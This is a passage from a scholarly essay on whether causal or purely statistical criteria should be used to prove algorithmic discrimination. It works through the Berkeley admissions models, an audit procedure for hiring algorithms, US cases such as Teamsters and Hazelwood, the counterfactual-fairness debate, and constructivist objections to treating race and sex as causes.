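Xiang, like Plečko and Bareinboim, relies on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show a causal connection. The decision is weaker support for causal criteria than it looks, because it was a disparate impact case and the cause at issue was a housing policy, not anyone's race.

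### Two models of Berkeley admissions

The Berkeley admissions data, in which a gap between men and women nearly vanished within departments, are the usual illustration of the second premise. Plečko and Bareinboim turn them into an imaginary lawsuit. A group of applicants sues the university for sex discrimination, and their evidence is that it admits men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. (The gap for the whole university was only 10 points. The larger figure probably comes from a widely used data set that covers just the six largest departments.)

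Let A be sex, with 1 for men and 0 for women, and let D be the department, with 1 for sciences and 0 for arts and humanities. Half of the applicants are men, and men choose science more often:

P(D = 1 | A) = 0.5 + 0.2A

So 70 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women apply to science. In the true model, which the court cannot see, admission depends only on the department:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A, D) = 0.1 + 0.7D

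Science departments admit 80 percent of their applicants and the others admit 10 percent. The overall admission rate is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.59 for men and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45 for women. The gap is 0.14, even though the university does not consider sex.

The applicants then hire a team of data scientists, whom Plečko and Bareinboim call "evil". The team tells the court that admission depends only on sex:

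P(Ŷ = 1 | A, D) = 0.1 + 0.14A

This gap is also 0.14, but all of it is direct discrimination. With these numbers the university would admit 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women, so anyone who knew the actual rates could rule out the second model. Replacing its 0.1 with 0.45 changes the rates to 59 and 45 percent, the same as in the true model, so no one could then tell the two models apart by their admission rates.

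After this change, no amount of data on sex and admission can distinguish the two models. Such data contain only four proportions, and both models imply the same values for them: admitted men make up 29.5 percent of all applicants, rejected men 20.5 percent, admitted women 22.5 percent and rejected women 27.5 percent. Demographic parity depends only on these proportions, so it must give the same result for a university that ignores sex as for one that considers only sex.

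The algebra shows how general the problem is. Let λ be the effect of sex on the choice of department, β the effect of department on admission, and α the direct effect of sex on admission. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives

gap = α + λβ

This is one equation with three unknowns. The true model has α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, and the false one has α = 0.14 and β = 0. Infinitely many other combinations also give 0.14.

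Data on departments break the tie:

| Applicants | Admission rate if only department matters | Admission rate if only sex matters |
|---|---|---|
| Men, science | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Women, science | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Men, arts and humanities | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Women, arts and humanities | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| All men | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| All women | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If admission depended only on the department, men and women applying to the same department would have equal chances. If it depended only on sex, the 14-point gap would appear in every department. The actual Berkeley figures are much closer to the first pattern.

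The comparison within departments is itself statistical, as a defender of statistical criteria could point out, but it reveals the cause only given assumptions that the data do not supply. Suppose that advisers discouraged all but the best-prepared women from applying to science, and that nobody recorded how well prepared the applicants were. The women applying to science would then be stronger than the men on average, and equal admission rates would be a sign that the university treated women more harshly. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that statistics are useless for finding causes. A more accurate version is that a statistic can reveal a cause only when combined with causal assumptions, which a purely statistical criterion leaves out.

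### Why demographic parity is not "admissible"

Plečko and Bareinboim generalize from the example. They call a measure admissible for a kind of discrimination if it is always zero when that discrimination is absent. A nonzero value of an admissible measure therefore proves that the discrimination is present. Demographic parity is not admissible for direct discrimination, because the gap between groups can be large even when nobody has considered the attribute.

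To state this formally, let M be a structural causal model. Let Q(M) be 1 if A is one of the inputs in the equation that produces the decision, and 0 if it is not. Let μ(M) be the value of some measure in that model. The measure is admissible for Q within a class of models Ω if

for every M in Ω: Q(M) = 0 ⇒ μ(M) = 0

or, equivalently, if μ(M) ≠ 0 implies Q(M) = 1. For demographic parity, μ(M) is the gap between the two groups' rates. In the true Berkeley model Q is 0 but μ is 0.14. The definition covers every model in the class, so this one counterexample is enough.

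Plečko and Bareinboim show that the gap is also not admissible for indirect discrimination or what they call spurious discrimination. Indirect discrimination operates through mediators. The sex-only model is a counterexample, since it has a gap of 0.14 but no indirect effect. Spurious discrimination is an association that arises from common causes of the attribute and the decision. Both Berkeley models have a gap, although neither contains a common cause.

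The gap fails all three tests because it combines all three kinds of association in one number. For example, courts in Broward County, Florida, use a program called COMPAS to predict who will commit another crime. The rate at which it classifies people as high-risk is 9 percentage points higher for non-white people than for white people. Part of that difference may arise because the groups differ in age and sex, part may come through records of earlier offences, and part may be a direct effect of race. Plečko and Bareinboim want to split the gap into separate measures that together account for the whole, each admissible for its own kind of discrimination.

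The natural direct effect, which here leaves each applicant's department unchanged, is an admissible measure of direct discrimination, meaning that it is always zero if sex is not an input to the decision.

An admissible measure raises no false alarms, but it may still miss cases. The natural direct effect is an average, so it can be zero when opposite prejudices cancel out. Demographic parity can both raise false alarms and miss cases. Suppose women applied to science more often than men, so that λ is −0.2, while β is 0.7 and the university gives men a direct advantage of 0.14. The gap is then 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0. Both sexes have an overall rate of 0.45, so demographic parity is satisfied, although the university treats every woman worse than a man in the same department.

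The result also depends on the class of models, since Plečko and Bareinboim prove it for a broad class that allows hidden common causes. If an analyst could rule those out, and department were the only other influence on admission that sex affects, the gap within each department would be admissible for direct discrimination too. Their proof therefore rules out demographic parity as a test of direct discrimination, but not every calculation from recorded data.

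### Which effect supporters choose

The third premise is true by definition, but it does not determine which effect to measure. In both Berkeley models, the total effect of sex on admission is 0.14, so neither the total effect nor counterfactual fairness can distinguish them. Only a criterion that isolates the direct path can, so the argument does not support all causal criteria equally.

Supporters of causal criteria propose different tests. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to the direct effect because, they say, the legal test holds everything else constant. Carey and Wu recommend average effects that include every causal path, taken over the whole population or one group, partly because analysts can estimate them without drawing a full causal graph. Xiang would change only how the employer perceives the applicant, asking whether a company would have hired a woman if it had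 thought she was a man. This isolates the company's own bias, whereas asking whether it would have hired her if she had been born male brings in everything that might have gone differently in her life, including her choice of college and career.

Xiang sees an advantage in having to make this choice openly. An analyst has to specify what the imagined change is and when it happens, and a judge can then decide whether those assumptions are reasonable. Suppose police have patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily, and a jurisdiction wants to correct for this in a program that predicts reoffending. It would have to estimate what arrest rates would have been with equal policing, and a court could examine that estimate.

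### An audit that compares an algorithm with past decisions

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, turn the argument into a procedure for programs that outsiders cannot inspect. They cite *Pickett*, a criminal case in which experts testified that reverse-engineering a DNA-matching program could take eight and a half years.

Their audit adds a second question to the usual but-for test, namely whether the decision would have been the same if the organization had not used the algorithm. To answer it, they calculate the total effect of the protected attribute twice, once on past human decisions and once on the algorithm's predictions. The comparison has seven possible results:

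| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Match | The two effects are equal |
| Amplification | Same direction, but the algorithm's effect is larger |
| Mitigation | Same direction, but the algorithm's effect is smaller |
| Reversal | The effects have opposite directions |
| Neutralization | Only the human decisions show an effect |
| Spurious disparity | Only the algorithm shows an effect |
| No disparity | Neither shows an effect |

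Binkyte and colleagues suggest that a match points to the organization's existing practices as the source of discrimination, while amplification or a spurious disparity points to the algorithm's design and use.

They test the audit on simulated hiring data in which the attribute is political affiliation (which Title VII does not protect). The employer hires 28.9 percent of liberals and 37.3 percent of conservatives, a gap of 8.4 points. Much of this is due to socioeconomic status, a confounder in the simulation. After adjusting for it, the total effect of being liberal on the human decisions is slightly positive, at about 0.027. That small figure conceals large effects in opposite directions. The direct effect is −0.117, but liberals do more community service, which raises their chances by 0.135, and where they live adds another 0.027. (The parts do not add up exactly because the model is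 not linear.)

Binkyte and colleagues then audit four algorithms, none of which uses political affiliation as an input. One reproduces the human effect. Another relies mostly on where applicants live and has an effect of −0.084, which counts as a reversal. A third, which they built to be biased, has an effect of −0.219. The fourth emphasizes community service and has an effect of +0.081. They describe it as the fairer predictor, but it counts as amplification in the audit. The categories describe how an algorithm changes a disparity, and people still have to judge whether the change is good.

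The simulation shows that an algorithm can harm a group without using the attribute, and that an auditor can detect this from the outside. But it also shows why the total effect is a doubtful measure of disparate treatment. Under the question in *Carson*, which holds everything else the same, the direct penalty of almost 12 points would be the main evidence. Yet an algorithm that copied the human decisions exactly, including the penalty, would get the result "match" with a small effect in favour of liberals, which would not reveal the penalty.

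The second but-for question also differs from the first. If a manager would have rejected a woman because of her sex and the algorithm does the same, her sex changed the outcome even though the algorithm did not, so she could still have a claim for disparate treatment. Comparing the algorithm's decision with the manager's is more useful for deciding whether the algorithm or the organization's earlier practice is responsible.

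The audit doesn't require the program's code, but it does need past decisions, records of the protected attribute and data on possible confounders, which organizations often lack or refuse to share. Binkyte and colleagues also think courts may prefer simpler statistics unless experts can explain a causal model clearly and justify its assumptions. Carey and Wu, who cite *Carson* as an example of judges using counterfactual language, acknowledge that courts do not formally use causal models and that no legal standard connects the two kinds of causation.

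## The case for tests that need no causal model

An audit based on a causal graph requires data on confounders and an expert who can defend every arrow in the graph. A judge or regulator can avoid both requirements by checking which facts a program uses, or by comparing how often an employer selects members of each group. Courts drew inferences from hiring statistics decades before anyone proposed counterfactual fairness.

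### Removing the attribute

Computer scientists call the check on inputs "fairness through unawareness". A program passes if it never receives the protected attribute. If it also returns the same score whenever it gets the same record, it cannot score two applicants with identical records differently because one is a woman. That rules out the plainest kind of disparate treatment. The auditor needs only a list of the program's inputs, not data on anyone's race or sex.

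The test fits a principle that Xiang calls anti-classification, which holds that treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute is discriminatory. Many lawyers take this to mean that decision-makers should not consider the attribute at all. (A rival principle, anti-subordination, aims to dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering group membership.) US courts strongly prefer blind decisions, and some companies avoid using data on race or sex even to look for bias because they fear being sued.

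The US Department of Housing and Urban Development came close to writing a version of this test into federal regulations. Its proposed rule for disparate impact claims in housing (HUD, 2019) would have let a lender or landlord defeat a claim about a model by disclosing its main inputs. The defendant would have had to show that none of them was a substitute or close proxy for a protected attribute, and that the model predicted credit risk or something similar. According to the privacy group EPIC (2019), a defendant could also get this protection by showing that an outside party was responsible for the model or by having a neutral expert approve it.

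HUD's proposed rule was meant to follow *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court required "robust causality" to keep defendants from being held liable for disparities they did not create. *HUD Proposes Rule That Could Make it Harder to Bring Housing Discrimination Lawsuits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes HUD's reasoning that these defences would show "the lack of a robust causal link" between the model and the disparity. HUD was therefore treating a list of inputs as evidence about causation.

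Xiang and Raji object that the presence or absence of the attribute, or of close proxies, does not show whether a causal connection exists. Upturn (2019), a group that studies technology and civil rights, told the department that a model can have large discriminatory effects even if none of its inputs is a close proxy. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that the rule would protect models even if their results were blatantly discriminatory. The final rule, issued in September 2020, left the defence out, and the department said it was "premature" to address algorithms more directly.

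A model can infer an attribute from many weak clues, even if none of them is a close proxy for it. Suppose a program has 25 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Each fact is true of 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men, and the facts are independent of one another within each sex. If there are equal numbers of women and men, guessing an applicant's sex from one fact is right 60 percent of the time. Guessing from the majority of the 25 facts is right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 such facts it is right about 98 percent of the time.

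In the invented hiring program from earlier, S = 5E + 3H + 4A, deleting the 4-point bonus for men still leaves them 16 points ahead on average, because they have more experience (E) and more hobby points (H). A developer might instead remove the attribute by training a new model to predict the old scores from E and H alone. If half of the applicants are men, and the background factors U and V are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, linear regression gives weights of about 5.67 for experience and 3.67 for hobbies. Men are then 18.7 points ahead, so the larger weights on experience and hobbies have restored two-thirds of the bonus.

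A defender of the test can reply that the program still treats identical records identically, and that complaints about correlated inputs belong under disparate impact. This is a good answer to the 16 points but a less convincing one to the other 2.7, which exist only because the old program favoured men.

### Inferring intent from statistics

Courts cannot test a human decision by removing an input, since a manager usually knows an applicant's sex. They therefore often have to infer the reason for a decision from its results. They do this most openly in "pattern or practice" cases, in which the government accuses an employer of discriminating systematically. In *Teamsters*, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that discrimination was the company's standard procedure, "the regular rather than the unusual practice".

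The trucking company objected that figures for the general population include many people who could not or would not drive a truck. The Court answered with figures for people who already drove for the company. Of 2,919 white drivers, 62 percent had long-distance jobs, compared with 7 percent of 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers. The company also blamed low turnover, but it had hired hundreds of long-distance drivers between July 1965 and January 1969, none of them Black. The Court agreed with the appeals court that "the inexorable zero" was the company's real problem.

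The Court reasoned that an employer who does not discriminate will, in time, usually have a workforce that roughly resembles the community. A large and lasting gap therefore needs an explanation, and the employer is in the best position to give one. This is the strongest argument for statistical proof. The plaintiff does not have to draw a graph of every possible cause of the gap, because the employer has a strong incentive to point out any innocent ones.

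The U.S. Supreme Court applied the idea to a school district near St. Louis in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Principals there chose teachers with almost no guidance and gave weight to qualities such as "personality, disposition, appearance, poise". In the two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers, 15 of the 405 teachers the district hired were Black.

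To judge whether 15 is suspiciously low, suppose that race played no part and each hire was a random draw from a pool of qualified teachers. If a share p of the pool is Black and the district hires n teachers, then

expected number of Black teachers = np

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p))

The standard deviation measures how far the number would typically stray from its expected value by chance. The Court borrowed a rule of thumb from an earlier case on jury selection, under which a difference of more than two or three standard deviations casts doubt on the idea that race played no part. The government and the district disagreed about the pool:

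| Pool of teachers | Share who were Black | Expected among 405 hires | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis city and county | 15.4% | 62.4 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Chance can practically be ruled out as the cause of the larger shortfall, but less clearly as the cause of the smaller one. Justice Stevens, who dissented, reported a law clerk's calculation that chance would produce a disparity that large only about 5 percent of the time.

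The U.S. Supreme Court held that gross disparities alone can, in a proper case, establish an initial case of discrimination that the employer must answer. But it sent this case back to the trial court to choose the right comparison pool. The district wanted to exclude the city because the city's schools were trying to keep their teaching staff 50 percent Black. Small differences in the pool matter, since the shortfall passes two standard deviations if the pool is about 6.1 percent Black and three if it is about 7.7 percent.

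The Court told the trial judge to consider how far the city's policy had changed its staff "from what it would otherwise have been", and how many teachers it had drawn away who might have applied to Hazelwood. Both questions are counterfactual. The method doesn't need a causal graph, but the choice of pool depends on a judgment about who would have applied and been available in other circumstances. Data on actual applicants would have reduced the guesswork. Justice White, in an opinion printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), agreed with the *Hazelwood* decision but complained that such data had been relatively neglected.

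Even with the right pool, the calculation can rule out only chance. Hazelwood preferred applicants who had already worked there as student or substitute teachers. If few of them were Black, that preference alone could have produced a shortfall. A court can infer intent only after the employer has had the opportunity to offer such explanations and has failed to support them.

### Cleaner evidence from algorithms

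Data on human decisions are noisy because managers apply different standards, and the same manager may be harsher on a bad day. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that algorithms produce the cleanest statistical evidence that discrimination law has ever had. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an auditor can run it again under controlled conditions. It is "flat", meaning that it is one fixed process rather than a mixture of motives, habits and office culture. A large language model's output varies from run to run, but the overall pattern is stable. Kim and Eisler cite a study in which such models' evaluations of about 361,000 résumés showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

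This consistency matters in court because a plaintiff who claims disparate impact must identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the plaintiffs failed to show a common practice behind the separate choices of thousands of managers. By contrast, the federal court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025) described an AI system for screening applicants as a "unified policy" and preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action.

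Kim and Eisler think such cases are rare mainly because plaintiffs lack information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result. They therefore recommend using fictitious applicants as testers, requiring companies to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to audit.

The argument explicitly concerns disparate impact, under which a plaintiff can begin by showing that a practice produces unequal results, whatever happens inside the model. A June 2026 Justice Department memo indicated that the administration would no longer pursue such claims, on constitutional grounds. The argument helps less with disparate treatment, because measuring a gap precisely does not explain it. The 14-point gap in the Berkeley example would be just as repeatable whether or not the university considered sex. Rerunning a program with altered inputs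 is more useful, but an auditor who changes only the applicant's sex is performing an intervention, which is a causal test.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) make a more radical case for statistical tests in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They argue that counterfactual fairness, the best-known causal criterion, adds almost nothing to such tests, and they try to prove that it and demographic parity each lead to the other. Their main assumption is that the background factors U are independent of the protected attribute A. They argue that this follows from the usual definition of U as factors that no observed variable causes, together with the common practice of drawing graphs in which nothing causes A.

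The proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity has three steps. In the hiring example it goes as follows:

1. Counterfactual fairness requires that, for women with any given record, the chance of being hired be the same as it would have been if they had been men.
2. Averaging over the records of all the women who applied gives P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0). In other words, the effect of treatment on the treated is zero: the program would have hired the same share of these women if they had been men.
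3. Because U is independent of sex, the women have the same mix of background factors as the men. As men, they would have been hired at the men's actual rate, so the two groups' rates are equal.

Under this assumption, a program that fails demographic parity also fails counterfactual fairness, and an auditor can detect both failures from selection rates alone.

To prove the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They treat its output as the estimate of each person's background factor u and define a new predictor that returns u. Changing a person's sex does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that the proof lets them build a causal model of their choice.

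They also compared three algorithms based on the original work on counterfactual fairness with simpler ones, using the law school data and two other data sets. Two simple methods that enforce demographic parity did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of them measures how many standard deviations a person's original score is from their group's average and converts the result to a common scale, which preserves the ranking within each group.

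Ricardo Silva, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that one of the three algorithms in the experiment was merely fairness through unawareness, which counterfactual fairness was meant to replace. He accepts the three-step proof for the simplest kind of graph, but not in general. The proof can fail, for instance, when a predictor uses variables that come before the attribute. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose grandparents owned a home, which is true of 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants. Changing an applicant's own race would not change what the grandparents owned, so the rule is counterfactually fair on such a graph, but the approval rates are 30 points apart.

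Silva rejects the other direction altogether, and gives a counterexample that works as follows with invented numbers. Test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and average 60 for women and 70 for men. The predictor is

Ŷ = (score − group average) / 10

Its values have the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. A woman who scores 80 gets Ŷ = 2. What she would have got as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between the score each person would have as a woman and the score the same person would have as a man. As a man, her Ŷ would follow a bell curve with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ²:

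| ρ | Her average score as a man | Her average Ŷ as a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 1 |
| 0 | 70 | 0 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man, so neither records nor experiments can reveal ρ. Many models use equations such as X = A + ε, where the error ε stays the same when A changes, which amounts to assuming that ρ is 1. Demographic parity can then lead to counterfactual fairness, but only because of this untestable causal assumption.

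The counterexample is damaging because its predictor has the same form as the simple rescaling method in the experiment. Silva is right about this direction, since a predictor's output does not become a background factor just by being called one, and a model chosen to suit the predictor cannot be used to determine what would have happened to a real applicant.

Rosenblatt and Witter have a point about double standards, however. Critics often fault demographic parity for ignoring real differences between groups, but praise counterfactual fairness. Where the three-step proof applies, a counterfactually fair program must also equalize the groups' selection rates, so it is open to the same criticism.

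### When a statistical test can stand in for a causal one

Other work asks which statistical test matches counterfactual fairness in a particular situation. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, find that the answer depends on how the attribute came to be associated with the outcome in the data:

| Source of the association | Example | Matching criterion |
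|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether police and prosecutors pursue a crime, but not whether a person commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Both having a disease and being better off make a person more likely to have the lab tests that supply the data | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on people who became customers, which depends on their finances and the protected attribute | Calibration |

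The results require that nothing confounds the attribute with the other variables and that causal effects do not happen to cancel out exactly. They also require the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once the attribute is known, only the parts of the record that it does not influence help to predict the outcome. In hiring, this last assumption would fail if sex influenced career breaks and the breaks helped to predict job performance even after accounting for sex and everything that sex does not influence.

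The matching criterion is easy to compute, but choosing it requires a causal account of the data. An auditor who believes that arrest records reflect biased policing would use demographic parity, while one who believes the bias comes from how people entered the data set might use equalized odds. The two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, find another link, using a model of students' grades. V is a student's underlying ability, which is independent of gender. Homework and class participation depend on ability, gender and chance events, such as a distracting neighbour. If an analyst can work out V exactly from a student's record and gender, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity within each level of ability:

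P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 1), for every v and y

This test is stricter than ordinary demographic parity. Suppose half of the girls and half of the boys have high ability. A program recommends 90 percent of the high-ability boys, 10 percent of the other boys, and 50 percent of the girls at each ability level. It recommends 50 percent of each group overall, which satisfies demographic parity, but it treats high-ability girls much worse than high-ability boys.

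The equivalence avoids the problem of the unknown ρ by redrawing the chance events for each counterfactual, even one in which the student's gender stays the same. It therefore compares students of equal ability, regardless of any particular student's good or bad luck. The analyst also has to know how to calculate ability from the record, and Generali Lince and colleagues assume this knowledge.

### One person's case

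Disparate treatment law protects individuals, but a group comparison can be convincing without identifying any victim. In *Teamsters*, the trial court found strong evidence of harm to 30 employees and some indication of harm to four more. For over 300 others in the affected group, it found no evidence that they were "either harmed or not harmed individually". The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this at the first stage of the case, where the issue was whether the company had a discriminatory practice, and left proof of individual injury to later proceedings.

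The *Hazelwood* figures show that evidence of discrimination can be strong for a group but weak for any one applicant. Measured against the government's choice of labor pool, the district hired about 47 fewer Black teachers than expected. The number of Black applicants was in dispute, but suppose the district rejected 300 who were qualified. If discrimination explained the whole shortfall, about 47 of them would have been hired without it. One of the 300 picked at random would have only about a 16 percent chance of being in that group, even though the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

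Checking a program's inputs is more informative about an individual in one respect. If the program never received a woman's sex, directly or in another form, a man with an identical record would have got the same score. But the check cannot show whether her record would have been different if she had been a man, or whether the program weighs her hobbies only because earlier managers preferred men.

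The courts in *Hazelwood* had to look at applicants one at a time to find individual victims. The government presented the cases of 55 rejected Black applicants. The trial court found no discrimination against any of them, but the appeals court applied the *McDonnell Douglas* steps and found 16 cases that the district had not rebutted.

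## The objection that race and sex cannot be changed while all else stays the same

Some statisticians doubt that it makes sense to ask what would have happened to a person had their race or sex been different. In 1986 Paul Holland defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation", a view he shared with Donald Rubin. They define the effect of a treatment as the difference between a unit's outcome with the treatment and the same unit's outcome without it. A cause must therefore be something the unit could, at least in principle, either undergo or not. A drug meets this condition, but Holland argued that an attribute such as race does not, since a unit with a different attribute would "no longer be the same unit".

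*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) takes its title from a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian puts on white makeup and finds that a New York bank will lend him $50,000 without collateral. Kohler-Hausmann sees two problems with changing only his race. The first is practical, since nobody can change a person's race at the moment a banker makes a decision. The second is one of timing, because Murphy's schooling, work and way of speaking all came after he was born Black. A man who had lived as white until the age of 23 would differ from him in most of these respects. An analyst who holds them fixed removes some of the effects of race, while one who lets them change is no longer comparing Murphy with himself at the bank.

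The practical part is easier to answer. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's comparison with smoking. Researchers may not force people to smoke, but they can still learn its effects by comparing smokers with similar nonsmokers. It is harder to decide who counts as "similar" for race, and the causal criteria differ on this. The direct effect holds the applicant's experience fixed, whereas counterfactual fairness lets it change, as when the woman with five years of experience became a man with seven.

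### Changing a perception instead of a person

In 2011 James Greiner and Rubin proposed studying race by making the decision-maker the unit and the applicant's perceived race the treatment, the same change that Xiang later recommended. An experimenter can influence a perception, so it meets Holland's condition. The treatment occurs when the decision-maker forms the perception, so everything that happened to the applicant before then counts as background.

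A lawsuit over traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, shows why that moment matters. An expert for the government analysed 20,059 forms filled out by sheriff's deputies and estimated how being Latino affected what happened after a stop. The judge objected that the expert had not adjusted for factors such as the driver's attitude toward the deputy. Kohler-Hausmann points out that this adjustment would be a mistake under Greiner and Rubin's approach. The deputy has already seen the driver by then, so the recorded attitude may be a result of how the deputy reacted to the driver's ethnicity.

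The approach also assumes that perceiving someone as Black means the same thing to every decision-maker, that how they came to that perception does not matter, and that one decision-maker's choice does not depend on which applicants another sees.

The approach still covers roughly what disparate treatment law covers. The question in *Carson* was about the employer's own response to race, and an employer can be liable for that without being responsible for the employee's schooling. The approach leaves out disadvantage that built up earlier, which is a serious omission in a study of inequality but a smaller one in a claim against a single employer. It also counts some cases that the statute's words may not cover. If a manager rejects a white applicant whom he wrongly believes to be Black, perceived race made the difference, but Title VII refers to "such individual's race".

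An auditor can rerun a program with a different entry for sex only if the program takes sex as an input. Otherwise the auditor has to decide which other inputs carry information about sex, which raises the original difficulty again.

### When an effect is part of the category

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate over manipulation has missed a deeper problem. She holds a constructivist view of race, on which racial categories come from a history of slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity rather than from biology. Skin colour marks membership in a category, but the category consists of social relations and meanings. If so, unequal schooling may be part of what race is, and a graph with an arrow from race to schooling would wrongly treat the two as separate.

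The objection depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later, whereas two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, bonded together, constitute a water molecule. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use Catholicism as a social example. It would be odd to measure the effect of being Catholic while "controlling for" the Pope, the Mass and the resurrection, because those beliefs and practices make the religion what it is.

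They apply the idea to Pearl's graph of the Berkeley admissions. With A for sex, D for department and Ŷ for the decision, its two equations are

D = f(A)

Ŷ = g(A, D)

Interventions rely on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can replace one equation without changing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject it in this case. They argue that mathematics is "a male-y thing" partly because more men apply to study it, and that this pattern helps give sex its social meaning. Changing who applies could therefore also change how admissions staff respond to an applicant's sex.

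Some invented numbers show the difference this makes. As in the earlier Berkeley model, 70 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women apply to science departments, and the other departments admit 10 percent of everyone. But here the science departments admit 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women. Suppose that women began to apply to science as often as men. Under modularity, g stays the same, so science departments still favour men. But if professors favour men because the mix of applicants makes them see science as a male subject, the preference might disappear. Suppose the science departments then admit 70 percent of all applicants.

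| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current applications | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Equal applications, same preference | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Equal applications, no preference | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

A defender of causal graphs could add a variable for how strongly the professors associate science with men, and let it depend on who applies. The new graph would give the last row. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply that the graph still separates sex from its meaning. For predicting admissions, though, the added variable seems good enough.

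One woman's complaint does not need the repair. Changing the sex on a single application does not change the overall pattern of applications, so her chance of admission to science would rise from 70 to 80 percent on either account. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that changes to one individual are easy to imagine, such as telling a decision-maker that a Catholic candidate rejects papal infallibility. But they deny that such a change isolates the effect of the category from everything that gives it meaning. Their objection is strong against forecasts about a reformed society, but weaker against a but-for test in an individual case, which concerns how people respond to a person's sex now.

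They also argue that only social meaning can explain why such a response is discrimination. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind. But earlobes do not shape people's schooling, careers or standing, so her dislike is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. This explains well why Congress listed sex in Title VII and left out earlobes. But the statute already contains the list, so a court can ask whether a listed attribute made the difference without working out why it was listed.

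Kohler-Hausmann goes further and calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words such as "brutality" that both describe and condemn an act. On her definition, a practice is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. She therefore rejects defining disparate treatment as an effect of race and disparate impact as an effect of something merely correlated with race. If poor schooling is part of race, an employer who acts on it cannot claim to have acted on something other than race.

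However, US law does separate the two doctrines, and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledges that she has no new legal test to replace the causal one. Her argument is therefore more useful as a criticism of the distinction than as a guide for a judge who has to apply it.

### What a perception of race contains

Greiner and Rubin's approach avoids defining race, but it still has to define a perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the same problem arises for perception. A prosecutor who learns that a suspect is Black notes a skin colour, but may also form expectations about the suspect's income, neighbourhood and past contact with the police. They cite experiments in which typically Black names led people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records, and another in which people were more likely to see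 a push as violent if a Black man did it.

They illustrate this with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist named Ursula shows people two versions of a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. The movements are identical, but viewers see different actions. When the woman has a pointed hat and warts, they see a witch casting a spell. When she has neither, they see "a muggle lady moving a branch and talking to herself".

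Some researchers adjust for income or criminal record to isolate the effect of race. If beliefs about income are part of perceiving race, the adjustment removes some of the effect they set out to measure. They may have a good reason to remove it, for instance because they think prosecutors may fairly consider a criminal record, but statistics alone cannot justify that judgment about fairness.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the point to a 2022 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white suspects at similar rates when their alleged offences, prior arrests and other recorded details were the same. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had little effect on charging there. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the same arrest record can mean different things for people who faced different risks of arrest.

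Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the people in each group have broken the law. Police have arrested 60 percent of the Black offenders and 30 percent of the white ones, and have arrested nobody who is innocent. The share of people without an arrest who have never broken the law is then

Black: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71

White: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.59

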